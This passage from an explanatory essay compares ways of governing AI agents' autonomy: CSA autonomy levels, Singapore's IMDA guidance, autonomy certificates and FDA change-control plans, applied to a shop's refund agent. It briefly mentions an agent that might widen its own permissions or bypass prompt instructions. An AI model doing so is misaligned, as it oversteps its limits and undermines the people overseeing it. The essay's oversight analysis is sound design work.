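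The published evidence that the scheme works is one anecdote. A healthcare IT team introduced an agent this way after a near miss, and people approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. The number of mistaken approvals isn't reported. The post directs organisations that want help, training or certification to a company, MassiveScale.AI. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance built the scheme into its wider guidance in *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), which suggests that more firms will encounter it.

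Singapore's framework has no ladder of this kind and leaves the decision to the organisation. IMDA advises organisations to weigh the likelihood and impact of harm, limit the agent's tools and permissions from the start, and then roll it out gradually under monitoring. It says people should approve significant steps, such as irreversible actions. It also recommends auditing the approvers, for example by tracking how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. That would help with the weakness in the alliance's measure, since an approver who accepts everything within two seconds provides little evidence about the agent.

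One of IMDA's case studies comes from Dayos, a company that automates business software. Dayos scored each type of IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions.

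Keeping permission changes away from the agent makes sense, because an agent that can edit permissions may be able to widen its own. But the automated 60% includes "access requests", and granting someone access is close to changing a permission. The arrangement's safety therefore depends on how Dayos distinguishes the two. The company says it will reconsider the top tier as safeguards improve.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes moving the decision to a third party outside the organisation, such as a government institute or a non-profit. The third party would issue autonomy certificates, which state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. The developer would submit the agent with a written case for a level, and the third party would run private tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer changed the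 tools or the environment, the certificate would need renewing, although minor updates could go through faster.

The paper suggests testing the agent first with no help from a user. If it falls short of a set success rate, the testers add a little user involvement each round, beginning with simple approvals, until it succeeds. Its autonomy level depends on how much involvement it needed, which ordinary benchmarks don't measure. A certificate would show that the agent will behave at a certain level of autonomy and no higher, but not that this level is safe for the shop's refunds.

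An outside certifier is even further from the work than a board, but it would have tested the agent itself, whereas a board reading a form has not. The requirement to renew also deals with a gap in the alliance's minimum times. If the shop replaces the model behind its agent in week seven of eight, the evidence from the first six weeks is about a different agent.

### Approving limits in advance

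At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), people can approve the limits of future changes to medical devices that use AI, which makers want to update often. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety needs a new submission. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a maker can instead describe its planned changes when it first seeks authorisation. The plan must also include the methods and pass marks for testing each change, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The August 2025 edition keeps all three parts.

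Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without asking again, as long as it follows the plan's methods and the results meet the plan's pass marks. A change that departs from the plan will probably need a new submission, and a change to the plan itself generally will too. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, unlike a bundled request. For changes that software makes automatically, it suggests setting limits on how far they may go. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main routes to market.

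The web shop could do something similar. The head of customer service might sign a plan that raises the agent's refund limit from £20 to £50 after staff have checked 3,000 refunds and found no errors, and to £100 after another 3,000. Software would raise the limit only when the agent met the criteria. Sending a refund to a new bank account would be outside the plan and would need a new signature.

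Under this arrangement, one person makes a single decision, with time to think, and later steps don't wait in a queue for approval. It gives critics of boards an automatic gate and still has a named person who has accepted a stated amount of risk, as defenders want. It resembles a standard change in ITIL, except that the evidence needed for each step is written down beforehand.

The comparison has limits. A device must stay within its intended use, and the FDA thinks most changes to the conditions a device is meant for are hard to assess in advance. By the same logic, a plan could cover a higher refund limit but not access to the payroll system, because nobody could write sensible pass marks for a job the agent has never done. A device maker that departs from its plan risks seizure of the product or a court order. No such threat exists inside a firm, so the software that holds the permissions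 has to enforce the limits. The FDA's authorisations show that a regulator will accept this arrangement, but they don't show that devices updated this way fail less often.

| Scheme | Who decides | On what evidence | What narrows or ends the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Technical and business owners, with the security team and a risk committee at higher levels | Time, acceptance or accuracy, security tests, incidents | A significant incident demotes a Principal automatically |
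| IMDA | The organisation using the agent | Risk assessment, tests, gradual rollout | Problems found in monitoring lead to a new assessment |
| Autonomy certificates | An outside certifier | The developer's case and private tests | New tools or a new environment require renewal |
| FDA plans | The regulator sets limits and the maker applies them | Pass marks fixed in advance | Departing from the plan usually requires a new submission |

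### Designs both sides could accept

Both sides should be able to agree that the evidence should come before the request. The shop's agent could decide refund cases between £20 and £50 for a month without issuing any refunds, while staff decide the same cases without seeing its answers. Comparing the two sets of decisions would avoid the problem of approvers accepting whatever they see. Because real fraud is rare, the shop should add invented fraud cases. If the agent handles 60 of these correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for frauds of that kind is about 5%, compared with 63% after three real ones. The month of double work is hard to justify for a permission that could do little damage.

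One person would then approve the widening. That person should be responsible for the refunds budget, should not have made the request, and should see the exact permission and the comparison with staff decisions. A single approver can reply within a day, which cuts the break-even share from 24% to 4% in the invented example. With four signatures, each signer may assume that another has checked the details. Where the rules require independence, as the EU's standard for banks may, the approver can come from another department and still read the same evidence.

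The permission should also expire. It could lapse after 90 days, or as soon as the shop changes the model or its tools, a renewal rule borrowed from autonomy certificates. Expiry removes forgotten permissions and makes it less risky to grant broad ones at first. But ten agents with five permissions each would produce about 200 renewals a year, enough to make the approver click yes without reviewing them. Software could renew permissions for reversible actions when the agent's record has stayed within its limits, leaving the approver only those that allow irreversible actions.

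Software should be able to narrow a permission without approval, but widening it again should require a person's sign-off or an approved plan. If a weekly check finds too many wrong refunds, the limit would drop back to £20 at once. If the limit drops by mistake, staff approve some refunds by hand for a few days, which does much less harm than leaving a bad permission in place. The agent must not be able to edit its own limits or the checks that enforce them. IMDA advises building such controls into the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or forget an instruction in its prompt.

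Automatic narrowing misses the same kinds of problems as other gates, so someone still has to read a sample of the refunds. The rule should also let the agent finish any refund it has started. Otherwise, if the limit drops after the agent has sent the money but before it has marked the order as refunded, a member of staff may pay the customer again.
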